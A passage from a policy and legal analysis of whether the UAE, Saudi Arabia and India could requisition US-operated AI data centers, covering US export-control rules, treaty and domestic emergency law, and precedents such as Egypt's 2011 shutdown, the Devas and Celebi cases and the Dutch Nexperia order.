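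The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on 19 November. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. About 760 of Nvidia's older H100 processors would reach it, which is little more than 1% of the hall's GPUs even if all of them were H100s.

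The control also covers later changes of use, whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a host government took over the data hall and rented a few percent of it to a Chinese AI company, the US rule would cover the rental, but Washington would still have trouble enforcing it against that government.

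The US Commerce Department has threatened countries as well as companies. It may respond to governments that tolerate evasion of export controls with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower export status. These measures are the closest the US rules come to penalizing the host state. But they concern access by China and other restricted countries, so a host that seized a cluster for its own use would not face them under this policy.

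### Does the threat of lost supply restrain a host?

The threat of losing future chip supplies could deter Gulf governments from seizing data centers, because the Gulf wants many more chips than it has. Humain has spoken of 600,000 chips over three years, about 17 times the 35,000 approved in 2025. If the UAE seized a 200-megawatt hall, which would be 4% of Abu Dhabi's planned 5-gigawatt campus, it could lose US supplies and put the other 96% at risk. The seized chips would also lose value as newer models appeared, and the government would need spare parts and software updates to keep them running.

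The UAE's new status arguably gives Washington more to withdraw. Crowell & Moring expects the July rule to benefit trade in aerospace, defense, and oil and gas as well as AI, so a downgrade would hurt business well beyond one data center. Commerce could also act quickly. It announced the July rule and put it into force on the same day, without public comment, because export rules are exempt from the usual procedure. The November rule lets the Commerce secretary extend the chip license requirement to more countries.

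There is some evidence that this leverage works on companies. In late 2023, G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. But a company changing suppliers is a much smaller concession than a government giving up emergency powers during a war.

License conditions may do little to restrain a host government once the chips are installed. The United States can refuse the next shipment, but it can't easily stop a working cluster. A government under missile attack might value a month of computing now above a better relationship with the United States next year. It might also doubt that the United States would punish it. The July rule's stated reasons are things the United States wants from the UAE, including help against Iran, and it would need them most in the kind of war that might lead to a requisition.

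Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in Just Security that the July rule gave away US control over computing power for little in return. They see no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. They also argue that US officials now have less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which could make model weights harder to protect. Their main worry is Chinese access rather than Emirati seizure, but reduced visibility matters for both, because without regular reports and inspections Washington might not learn that a host had gained access to a cluster.

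Their warning that the July rule removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers in the UAE is now partly out of date, because the November rule restored a limit on large-scale use. Their description of "near-unfettered access" fits the Emirati government better than G42, whose exemption has an end date. Other state-owned companies still need licenses.

Supply leverage is probably strongest against a peacetime expropriation, when the host is still building and could lose years of orders. It is much weaker against a short wartime requisition, and weaker still against a secret access order. No public case has tested this leverage with AI chips.

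### An order to hand over the 200-megawatt hall

Suppose one of the eight US companies on the approved list operates a data hall in the UAE. The UAE then declares martial law and orders the company to hand over the hall and its GPUs to the defense ministry for six months.

Before 10 July 2026, the operator would have received the chips under a US license that named it as the user. It would have needed US permission to hand them over to the ministry, because the ministry would have been a new user. The operator could have shown the ministry the license and asked for time to consult Washington. Doing so would not have been a defense under Emirati law, and the operator's local staff would still have risked prison. But the ministry would have known that taking the chips might end further shipments, because the US Commerce Department could revoke outstanding licenses without notice.

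The operator might then have offered, as a compromise, to run the ministry's jobs on half the GPUs with its own staff. This would probably not have been an in-country transfer, because the operator would have kept the chips and BIS treated remote computing as outside its rules. A license condition could still have prohibited the arrangement.

Since 10 July, the defense ministry has been an approved recipient, so the operator can no longer object that US export rules require a license for the handover. The operator must still check for prohibited end uses. The answer depends on who takes over the chips, as the table shows.

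| New user of the chips | US license before 10 July 2026? | US license now? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE defense ministry | Yes | No |
| G42 or Core42 | Yes | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Another Emirati state-owned company | Yes | Yes |
| A private contractor using the chips for the ministry | Yes | Yes, unless it is on the list |

The operator therefore has a better argument if the ministry brings in an outside company to run the cluster. The ministry could avoid this by using its own engineers or, until April, G42's.

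The UAE government could also seize the operator's local subsidiary and leave the chips in place. The US exemption covers subsidiaries of the listed companies. Since a temporary seizure does not change ownership, the subsidiary would arguably remain an approved recipient even while it took orders from an Emirati official.

Export rules do little to help the AI laboratory protect its model. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule removed the export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the United States never enforced. The laboratory would have to rely mainly on encryption and US limits on disclosing customers' communications.

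A US operator in Riyadh could still point out that it would need a US license to hand over the chips to the Saudi defense ministry, an argument its counterpart in Abu Dhabi has been unable to make since July. The threat to Humain's future chip supply would give the Saudi government a reason to listen. An operator in Visakhapatnam would normally have no license requirement to cite and would have to make its case in an Indian court.

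## Do intergovernmental agreements override domestic emergency powers?

No AI agreement between the United States and the UAE, Saudi Arabia or India is known to stop the host government from requisitioning a data center. Most of these agreements look like statements of intent, and the only clearly binding one is a contract between two companies.

A stronger agreement would have to bind the host government under both international and domestic law. If the UAE promised the United States in a treaty never to requisition American-operated data centers, then requisitioned them under its martial-law statute, it would break international law. But the requisition order would still be valid under Emirati law, and a judge in Abu Dhabi might uphold it.

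### When an agreement binds a state

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. The test is whether the governments undertook legal duties, which judges infer from the wording and circumstances. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the signed minutes of a meeting of Gulf foreign ministers were binding, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make a legal agreement. A "memorandum" or "framework" on AI could therefore bind its signatories if it contained firm commitments.

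Three articles of the convention determine what happens when a binding treaty conflicts with domestic law:

- Article 26 requires states to perform their treaties in good faith.
- Article 27 bars a state from using its internal law to justify a failure to perform.
- Article 46 lets a state escape a treaty if its consent broke an internal rule about who may conclude treaties, but only if the breach was manifest and the rule was fundamentally important.

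Under Article 27, the UAE could not use its martial-law statute to excuse breaking a treaty. Article 46 would not help either, because it concerns the authority to make treaties, though it might matter if a host claimed that it had never properly approved the agreement. Nigeria made a similar argument in *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (2002) about a declaration that its head of state had signed but Nigeria had not ratified. The ICJ rejected the argument, partly because states have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutional rules.

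Saudi Arabia is a party to the convention. India and the United States are not, and the UAE does not appear to be. Whether a state is a party makes little difference, because courts treat the main rules as customary law that binds all states.

Enforcing an intergovernmental agreement is harder. The United States, the UAE and Saudi Arabia do not accept the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so the US government could sue either host at the ICJ only if a treaty provided for it or the host agreed. An ordinary treaty also doesn't give companies a right to sue.

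Investment treaties usually give companies that right, through arbitration against the host state, but the United States has no such treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia or India. It does have one with Bahrain, which requires restitution or compensation if the authorities requisition an American investment during a war or national emergency. AWS therefore has treaty protection for its data center in Bahrain but, at least as a US investor, not for those in the UAE. A US company could get treaty protection in the UAE by holding its business there through a subsidiary in a country that has an investment treaty with the UAE, but it would normally have to do so before a dispute was foreseeable.

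### Security exceptions and the plea of necessity

A binding treaty may still permit a requisition if it has a security exception. How much freedom the state has depends on the exception's wording. Some clauses allow measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, and an international court can then decide for itself whether a measure was necessary, as the ICJ did in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Other clauses, such as the one in the 2012 US model investment treaty, allow measures that the state "considers necessary", which leaves most of the judgment to the state.

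A state can lose even under the second form. In 2020, a World Trade Organization panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could keep a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers while relations between the two countries were severed. But it refused to apply the exception to Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute people who pirated the broadcaster's programs, because it saw no plausible link to security. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two countries later dropped the case, so the ruling never took formal effect.

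By the same reasoning, the exception would probably cover a host government that took over a data hall to run air-defense software during a missile attack. The government's case would be much weaker if it gave the hall to a state-owned company to sell chatbot subscriptions.

If the treaty has no security exception, the host can still plead necessity. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often treat as customary law, the breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. The plea fails if the host contributed to the situation or if the treaty rules out necessity.

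The "only way" condition would be difficult to meet for the hypothetical 200-megawatt hall. Seizing the hall would not be the only way if the UAE could run its defense software on G42's own clusters or pay the operator for computing time. Arbitrators do not always apply the test consistently. After Argentina's financial collapse in 2001, US investors in its gas industry brought treaty claims. The tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) rejected the plea of necessity, but the tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) excused Argentina from liability for about 17 months of the same crisis.

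A successful plea also excuses the state from its treaty duty only while the peril lasts. Article 27 of the same articles leaves open whether the state must pay for the losses it caused.

### Which law would a local judge apply?

The UAE's constitution does not rank treaties against federal statutes. Article 47 gives the Supreme Council of the seven emirates' rulers the power to ratify treaties by decree, and Article 125 requires the emirates to implement them. Emirati courts generally treat a ratified treaty as part of domestic law. The usual view is that it has about the same force as a federal statute, so the outcome of a conflict may depend on which rule is newer or more specific.

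Some Emirati statutes are expressly subject to treaties, including the civil-procedure rules on enforcing foreign judgments. The martial-law statute, by contrast, lets the Executive Authority suspend other laws. Officials could argue that this power covers the decree that gives a treaty domestic effect. An owner could reply that a power to suspend laws does not extend to promises made to another country, but the statute does not settle which reading is correct.

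Article 81 of Saudi Arabia's Basic Law provides that applying the Basic Law must not prejudice the kingdom's treaties. This gives a data center owner a useful argument against urgent measures under Article 62, because the king's power to take them comes from the Basic Law. But under Article 70 the king approves treaties by royal decree, just as he approves statutes, and Article 81 does not specify which prevails if a later decree conflicts with a treaty. The king could also temporarily suspend Article 81 in a war or declared emergency. The kingdom would still be bound by its treaty obligations to the other state, but the owner would lose its best domestic argument.

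Indian law is the clearest of the three. The government can sign a treaty without Parliament's approval, but the treaty does not change Indian law by itself. In *Maganbhai Patel v. Union of India* (1969), the Supreme Court held that legislation is necessary if a treaty restricts people's rights or alters the law. Article 253 of the constitution lets Parliament pass such legislation for the whole country, even on subjects that normally belong to the states. If a treaty and an act of Parliament conflict, Indian courts apply the act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gramophone Company v. Birendra Pandey* (1984).

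The Supreme Court applied this approach strictly in *Assessing Officer v. Nestle* (2023). It held that foreign companies could not claim lower tax rates under India's tax treaties until the government had issued a notification under the Income Tax Act. Similarly, an operator probably could not enforce a treaty promise not to requisition its data hall until that promise had been implemented in domestic law.

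A treaty can still help the operator in India if the statute is ambiguous, because courts prefer a reading that fits India's international duties. The operator might, for example, cite the treaty to support an argument that an AI data center is not a telecommunications network. The government can also keep its promise without a new law by not using its powers, but that protects the operator only as long as the cabinet chooses not to use them.

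### What the governments and companies have signed

| Instrument | Is the text public? | Is it binding? | Host access, requisition or disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, April 2024 | No | Yes, on the two companies | Arbitration in London; nothing reported on requisition |
| US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, May 2025 | Only official summaries | Unclear | Not mentioned in the summaries |
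| US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership, November 2025 | Only official summaries | Probably not | Nothing reported |
| US–India leaders' joint statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Yes | No | Only a general phrase on "undue access" |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Yes | Apparently not | A similar phrase; nothing reported on requisition or disputes |

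Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is only between two companies, Microsoft and G42, as *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) explains. The US and Emirati governments gave input during the negotiations. The agreement accompanied Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 and commits the companies to obey US export controls, raise security standards and prevent the diversion of technology. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault", which would separate the most advanced chips and model weights from the rest of the building.

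If G42 broke these commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties before arbitrators in London instead of an Emirati court, which is an advantage in a dispute with a state-linked landlord. But like a lease from G42, the agreement does not bind the UAE government, and G42 might use a government order as a defense. Without the text, it is impossible to tell whether the agreement covers that situation.

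It also appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centers, according to Chavez. Stargate UAE had no equivalent when he wrote in October 2025, so a laboratory that rents capacity there cannot assume that Microsoft's safeguards apply to it.

#### The US–UAE partnership

Stargate UAE falls under the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership of May 2025. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes it as a framework with "joint commitments" to protect critical technologies. The White House announced that the UAE would further align its national-security regulations with those of the United States and strongly protect American technology against diversion, according to Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

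The word "align" could in theory cover emergency law, but it appears in the context of export control. Diversion usually means that chips or their computing power reach an unauthorized user, such as a Chinese company. The UAE's own defense ministry was not a clear example of such a user even before July 2026, when the United States approved the ministry to receive advanced chips without a license. In the rule granting that approval, the Bureau of Industry and Security described license-free access as consistent with the May 2025 framework. The partnership has thus already affected US rules, whether or not it is legally binding.

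The two governments had promised a working group within 30 days to implement and monitor the partnership. Its first interagency meeting took place on 26 March 2026, ten months after the announcement. In the State Department's release, which the investment site UAE Preferred reproduces, US officials called their commitments "ironclad", including continued Emirati access to American chips, provided that the UAE demonstrably complied with security requirements. Emirati officials stated their "intent" to align more closely with US technology and standards while preserving the UAE's "sovereign decision-making". Requisition in an emergency is plainly a sovereign decision, so this wording would help the UAE argue later that it had not given up the power.

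The two governments also signed a memorandum on energy and AI in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. The National called it a preliminary agreement, which suggests it added no firm restriction on the host government.

#### The Saudi and Indian texts

The US and Saudi foreign ministers signed a Strategic AI Partnership later that month. The joint statement, as printed in Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*, describes a long-term partnership for economic security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls the agreement a memorandum of understanding that gives the kingdom access to American AI systems while protecting US technology from "foreign influence". That phrase is unlikely to mean Saudi Arabia's own influence. When the trade reporter Kelley asked for more details, the White House said none were available.

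The foreign ministers' signatures would support an argument that the partnership is binding, because international law presumes that a foreign minister can commit the state. The title "memorandum of understanding" suggests that it is not binding.

India has no known bilateral agreement with the United States on control of data centers. In February 2025, President Trump and Prime Minister Modi issued a joint statement that promised a road map for building American AI infrastructure in India. The road map was to identify obstacles to financing, power and connections, so it concerned the construction of data centers rather than India's powers over them once built.

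#### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

India's other commitments come through Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. India signed the group's declaration on 20 February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security*, 2026). Bhandari wrote in *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026) that few had expected India to sign so quickly. The UAE had joined in January. The declaration had seven signatories at its launch in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026, according to the think tank ITIF (2026).

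The *Pax Silica Declaration*, which the Lithuanian government has posted in full, states what its signatories "recognize", "believe", "seek" and "intend". It sets no deadlines, dispute procedure or consequences for a breach. It mentions data centers once, as part of the "trusted information networks" that the signatories hope to build.

The passage that comes closest to addressing requisition is about protecting critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". The signatories only "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government applies its own rules about what is undue. An operator might argue that a host government exerts undue control when it seizes the operator's data hall, but a government acting under its own emergency law would be unlikely to agree.

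Ten Pax Silica members, including the UAE, India and Qatar but not Saudi Arabia, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the declaration establishes a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the infrastructure includes communications systems, energy networks and digital platforms. The dangers they need protection from include "hostile control" and the unauthorized exposure of data.

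These words come closer to addressing a host's powers than anything in the first declaration. An order giving officials access to a laboratory's files would expose data, but the host would regard the order itself as authorization. "Hostile" also suggests an adversary rather than a signatory.

The signatories proposed five working groups, including one on "safe harbours and supply chain security hubs" and one on security and resilience. Governments could negotiate limits on host powers in either group. For now, the declaration leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out.

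### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia has proposed a more direct approach, a domestic statute that would let foreign law apply inside some data centers. The Saudi technology regulator, CST, published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until mid-May. The law still appears to be a draft, so nobody can rely on it yet.

The Saudi draft builds on the "data embassy", a data center in one country that holds another government's data under that government's control. Estonia arranged the first one with Luxembourg in 2017 to protect its state records from an attack at home. The draft would extend the model to commercial customers through three kinds of hub.

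| Hub | Who would use it | Foreign law admitted | What it would depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own purposes | That government's law | An agreement between the two states |
| Extended | An operator working under the foreign government's arrangement | That government's law | An agreement between the two states, and Saudi approval of the operator |
| Virtual | Customers of a cloud or data center company | The law of a designated foreign state, for the customers' content | Saudi approval of that state |

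A virtual hub would suit the US laboratory in the 200-megawatt hall best. If Saudi Arabia designated the United States, US law would govern the laboratory's stored content, and US courts could issue orders about it. A Saudi prosecutor who wanted the files might then have to ask US authorities for them. The operator could cite Saudi law when refusing a direct Saudi order, which would be much safer than citing a US statute.

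The protection would mostly cover data. Applying foreign law to a customer's content does not determine who may occupy the building, use the chips or cut the power. A private hub could have broader protection if the two governments agreed on immunities for the site, but the draft leaves the extent of those immunities to their agreement.

The draft would also let the kingdom act to defend its sovereignty and national security, and withdraw from an arrangement. How well the law protected a laboratory would depend on the conditions for using these powers. If Saudi Arabia could end a hub's status only after a year's notice, the laboratory could move its weights out before the protection ended. If it could act immediately on national-security grounds, the laboratory would lose the protection of foreign law during the kind of crisis it was meant to cover.

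Even a generous final version would be an ordinary Saudi law, which the king could amend by decree. He could still amend it after signing a treaty, but that would break a promise to another state.

### Do the agreements restrain hosts in other ways?

Supporters of these agreements generally argue that cooperation makes a seizure unlikely, not that the agreements limit emergency powers. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes "interlocking commitments" that include the Microsoft–G42 agreement, Pax Silica and a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. G42 is piloting this system to give US partners a live view of who uses American chips in the UAE. The embassy also cites the UAE's record of protecting US nuclear technology and the chip plants of GlobalFoundries, a US manufacturer with Emirati backing.

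The monitoring system could help US officials detect a requisition. If the defense ministry took over a G42 cluster, officials might see the new workloads within minutes, or see the data stop. But the system would not prevent the ministry from using the chips. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for the partnership, called it a "voluntary framework", so G42 could presumably leave it. It covers clusters that G42 owns and uses, which may not include a US operator's data hall.

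The UAE's investments in the United States probably offer better protection than any of the legal language. According to the White House, the UAE agreed in May 2025 to invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If it did so for the whole Abu Dhabi campus, it would have a stake in about 5 gigawatts of US capacity. The US president could freeze Emirati-owned data centers under emergency economic legislation, so each government would be able to act against the other's property.

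Chavez warns that the same Gulf investments could make US companies and officials reluctant to confront a host government, and leave the United States tied to multibillion-dollar projects that it can no longer oversee. He also warns that without "clear legal scaffolding", the host's sovereignty over the physical site may override American influence over it. The treaty rules support this second warning, since a state keeps its ordinary powers over property in its territory unless it has agreed to limit them.

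Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* acknowledges that critics call the group non-binding and unfocused, but considers it the best-placed group of its kind. Both views can be right, because governments can coordinate mineral supplies and factory investment without a court to enforce their promises. But a laboratory that wants to keep soldiers out of its data center needs a much firmer commitment.

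The United States and the UAE made firmer commitments in their 2009 agreement on civilian nuclear energy, which is a binding, published treaty. US law requires such agreements to guarantee that the partner will not use the supplied material and equipment for military purposes, and to let the United States demand their return in certain cases. A similar guarantee for AI chips would rule out requisition by a defense ministry, even if it did not mention requisition explicitly. But the UAE had no nuclear power industry in 2009 and needed American help to build one. It might bargain harder over chips, because it has already obtained license-free access for its government.

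### Wording that would displace a requisition power

Diplomatic law offers the clearest precedent. Under Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, an embassy's premises and property are "immune from search, requisition, attachment or execution". A commercial data center is not an embassy, so the two governments would have to grant it this immunity in a new agreement. An illustrative clause might read:

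> Neither Party shall use any law, including martial law and emergency legislation, to requisition, seize, take over the management of, or direct the use of a Covered Facility or its computing equipment, or to compel access to model weights stored there. The security exception in this Agreement does not apply to this Article, and neither Party may invoke necessity to justify breaching it.

Each part closes a gap in the existing texts. "Shall" creates a duty, whereas Pax Silica states only intentions. The list of verbs stops a government from calling a seizure something else, such as a direction to give its jobs priority. The reference to weights covers copying as well as seizure. The last sentence removes both excuses that international law would otherwise allow.

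The agreement should then define a covered facility to include equipment that the operator or tenant owns. It should also give companies their own right to arbitration, where emergency orders are available within days.

The host would also have to change its domestic law, or its officials might have to follow the old statute:

| Host | Domestic step | What the new law should provide |
|---|---|---|
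| UAE | Ratification by the Supreme Council, and an amendment to the 2009 martial-law statute | Covered facilities are exempt from seizure and other orders, and the Executive Authority may not suspend the exemption |
| Saudi Arabia | A royal decree that approves the treaty, and a royal order that amends the Basic Law | The treaty prevails over later decrees, and over urgent measures and suspensions in an emergency |
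| India | An act of Parliament under Article 253 | The treaty prevails "notwithstanding" any other law, and binds state governments as well as Delhi |

A government at risk of missile attack may refuse to give up its requisition power completely. A compromise could let it requisition computing capacity but not the tenant's model. The operator would get 48 hours to remove the weights and keys before handing over the machines, and the state would pay the price in the tenant's contract. For six months of the 200-megawatt hall, the state would owe about $560 million for the GPUs, compared with $120 million for the building alone. That bill would give it a strong reason to return the hall early.

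## What happened when governments used such powers?

In the best-documented cases, governments immediately got most of what they wanted, and the law mainly affected who paid afterward. Egypt shut down its phone and internet networks within hours in 2011. India cancelled a satellite contract that year and an airport company's security clearance in 2025, both before a court had heard the company affected. The Netherlands suspended its order over the chipmaker Nexperia after seven weeks, mainly because China had restricted exports of the company's chips.

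We found no record of a Gulf government declaring an emergency or requisitioning a private facility during the 2026 war with Iran, but wartime secrecy makes the record unreliable. We also found no public example of any government taking over an AI data center.

### Egypt's orders to phone companies

Mass protests against Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, began on 25 January 2011. Shortly after midnight on 28 January, the country's main internet providers disconnected from the rest of the world within minutes of one another. The government also ordered the mobile operators, Vodafone, Mobinil and Etisalat, to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone said that Egyptian law entitled the authorities to give this order and obliged the company to obey it.

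The legal basis was Article 67 of Egypt's 2003 telecommunications law. It lets the authorities take over the administration of any operator's networks, and call up its staff, in a disaster, a general mobilization or any other case concerning national security. The powers in Bahrain and Oman are similar, but Egypt's authorities need no declaration to act on the national security ground. Egypt had also been under a state of emergency since 1981, so operators could not have relied on a new declaration as a warning.

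Officials used the power first to suspend service and then to make the operators send pro-government text messages to their subscribers. Vodafone protested that it had not written the messages and could not change them. The second order used the operators' staff and equipment for the state's purposes. The equivalent for an AI company would be an order to run the government's computing jobs.

Vodafone's operating license gave it no grounds to refuse. A 1975 investment treaty between Britain and Egypt protected British investors, but Vodafone is not known to have brought a claim under it. The state also had influence as a shareholder through state-controlled Telecom Egypt, which owned about 45% of Vodafone's Egyptian business.

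Vodafone said it complied to protect its employees and because officials had the technical ability to shut down the network themselves, in which case restoring service would have taken much longer. An operator in a Gulf data center could face a similar choice between an orderly shutdown of its servers and having the utility cut the power.

Mobile calls resumed after about a day, and internet access returned on 2 February. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, estimated the direct cost of Egypt's five-day internet shutdown at $90 million. In May 2011, after Mubarak resigned, an Egyptian court fined him and two former ministers about the same amount for the damage to the economy. Egypt's highest administrative court reportedly overturned the fines in 2018.

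A similar order would affect the hypothetical 200-megawatt hall unevenly. A chatbot service would lose its users immediately, but a training run could continue.

### India's cancellation of the Devas contract

In 2005, Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease most of the capacity of two planned satellites to Devas, an Indian company with foreign investors. Devas intended to use the satellites' radio spectrum for mobile broadband and video. On 17 February 2011, the cabinet's security committee decided to annul the contract, and Antrix sent a termination letter eight days later.

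The government cited the needs of the armed forces and paramilitary police, as well as those of the railways, other public utilities and society in general. The government used no emergency statute. Antrix, owned by the same state that withdrew the spectrum, relied on the contract's force majeure clause, arguing that the cabinet's decision was outside its control.

The contract and two investment treaties did not delay the cancellation, but they did lead to large awards. In 2015, arbitrators under the contract rejected Antrix's defense and awarded Devas $562.5 million plus interest. Foreign investors brought separate claims against India under its treaties with Mauritius and Germany. The tribunals reached different conclusions about the same security decision:

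| | Mauritian investors | Deutsche Telekom |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the security exception | Covers measures "directed to" protecting essential security interests | Covers measures only "to the extent necessary" |
| Ruling | In 2016, a majority accepted the security claim for 60% of the spectrum and rejected it for the other 40% | In 2017, the tribunal rejected the security claim entirely |
| Compensation in 2020, before interest | About $111 million | About $93 million |

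Both tribunals took India's military needs seriously, but taking the whole spectrum for both military and civilian purposes weakened India's case. The tribunal in the Mauritian case also found that India had treated the investors unfairly by leaving them uninformed for months after its Space Commission recommended in July 2010 that the contract be annulled.

A host government that seized an AI cluster could face the same problem. Suppose it needed 60% of the GPUs for air defense and gave the other 40% to a state-owned company. If an investment treaty protected the investor, and a tribunal divided the claim in the same way and valued the cluster at the illustrative $560 million for six months, the state would owe about $224 million for the 40%.

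Winning in arbitration did not ensure payment. India had Devas wound up for fraud, and its Supreme Court upheld the decision in January 2022. The Delhi High Court then set aside the 2015 arbitration award on the contract, partly because of the fraud findings. Investors tried to collect by seizing Indian state property abroad. In June 2025, more than 14 years after the contract was cancelled, the US Supreme Court revived their attempt to enforce that award in the United States.

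The case is strong evidence that a tribunal will examine a government's security claim instead of simply accepting it, but weaker evidence that this deters governments. In 2016, India gave notice to end its investment treaties with dozens of countries, and the treaties with Mauritius and Germany ended the following year.

### Celebi's security clearance

On 15 May 2025, India's aviation security regulator revoked the clearance of Celebi, a Turkish-owned company that handled baggage, cargo and aircraft at nine Indian airports. In the order, which took effect immediately, the regulator gave no reason beyond national security. Five days earlier, a ceasefire had ended a brief conflict between India and Pakistan in which Turkey had supported Pakistan.

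Celebi could not work at an airport without the clearance, so losing it took away most of the value of its contracts. Delhi's airport operator terminated its agreements with Celebi and moved staff to other contractors, and Mumbai's airport also ended its contracts. The government took none of Celebi's property and needed neither a requisition law nor the company's cooperation.

Celebi argued that the aviation security rules entitled it to a hearing before it lost its clearance. On 7 July, 53 days after the revocation, the Delhi High Court dismissed the case. The judge had read evidence that the government submitted in a sealed envelope, and concluded that national security justified revoking the clearance without a hearing. A court in Mumbai had barred the airport there from finalizing a replacement contractor, but it lifted that order after the Delhi ruling. Celebi appealed in Delhi, and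 we found no decision on the appeal.

The High Court does not always defer to secret evidence. Jha's *Delhi HC slams MHA for not disclosing "secret" inputs* describes a case in which the home ministry cancelled a nonprofit's registration to receive foreign funds. The ministry would not show its security evidence even to the judge, and the court set aside the cancellation. An operator in India therefore has a better chance in court if the government refuses to show the judge its file. If the judge sees the file and finds it persuasive, Celebi's case suggests that the operator will probably lose.

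Of the Indian cases, Celebi is the closest to a US data center operator. It was a foreign service company working on premises it mostly did not own, and the dispute apparently arose from its home government's foreign policy, which it could not control. The main difference is that other companies could quickly take over baggage handling, while an AI cluster's operator would be harder to replace, particularly if its administrator accounts and software were controlled from abroad.

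### The Dutch order over Nexperia

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 for the first time. His order let him block or reverse major decisions at Nexperia for a year, including the transfer of assets or technology. Nexperia is a Netherlands-based company, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, that makes simple chips carmakers use in very large numbers. The government did not declare a national emergency, and it announced the order only on 12 October.

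The order was a security direction, as defined earlier, because Wingtech kept its shares and Nexperia continued to run its factories. A court imposed the stronger measures under ordinary company law, and these came close to a management takeover. The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal intervened in early October at the request of Nexperia executives. It found "well-founded reasons to doubt" that the company was being managed correctly, suspended its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and transferred control of Wingtech's shares to a Dutch lawyer, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026).

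US export controls contributed to the pressure on Nexperia. On 29 September, the day before the minister's order, the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by businesses on its trade blacklist, which included Wingtech. Court documents later showed that US officials had told the Dutch government in June that Zhang would probably have to be replaced for Nexperia to avoid those restrictions. The controls gave the host government a reason to intervene, although export controls are usually discussed as a possible restraint on host governments.

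China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of the company's finished chips. Carmakers in several countries warned of shortages, and some cut production. China began to allow exemptions in November. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, and described this as a gesture of goodwill. Wingtech had reportedly given notice of a claim under the Dutch–Chinese investment treaty, but the chip shortage is a much more likely reason for his decision.

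The court's measures remained in force. In February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation of Nexperia. On 11 November, it found that Nexperia's Chinese unit and Wingtech had undermined its earlier rulings, and ordered them not to interfere with Nexperia's normal business and to respect the powers of the officials it had appointed. It also told Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in a Chinese court, as Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026) reports.

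Wingtech could face penalties of up to 300 million euros, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China. In late August, a court in Dongguan had already frozen about 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) in assets held by Nexperia and a related company, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, the newspaper reports in *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).

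Temporary control of Nexperia may now lead to a permanent change of ownership. The court-appointed officials plan to find out whether investors would buy a majority or minority stake in the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the group, but the officials deny that they plan to divide the company.

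The Dutch authorities gained legal control of Nexperia's headquarters, but not practical control of its factory in Dongguan, where managers stopped following instructions from the Netherlands. A host government that took over a US operator's local subsidiary would instead control the building and the chips, but might still depend on the US parent company to run them.

### The Gulf during the 2026 war

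The war gave Gulf governments ample legal grounds to use their emergency powers. By 9 April, Emirati air defenses had engaged 537 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,256 drones, according to Cengiz, Battaloglu and Al Qawasmi in *The U.S./Israel War against Iran and its Implications on GCC Security*. The attacks killed 13 people and hit airports, a port, a refinery and digital infrastructure.

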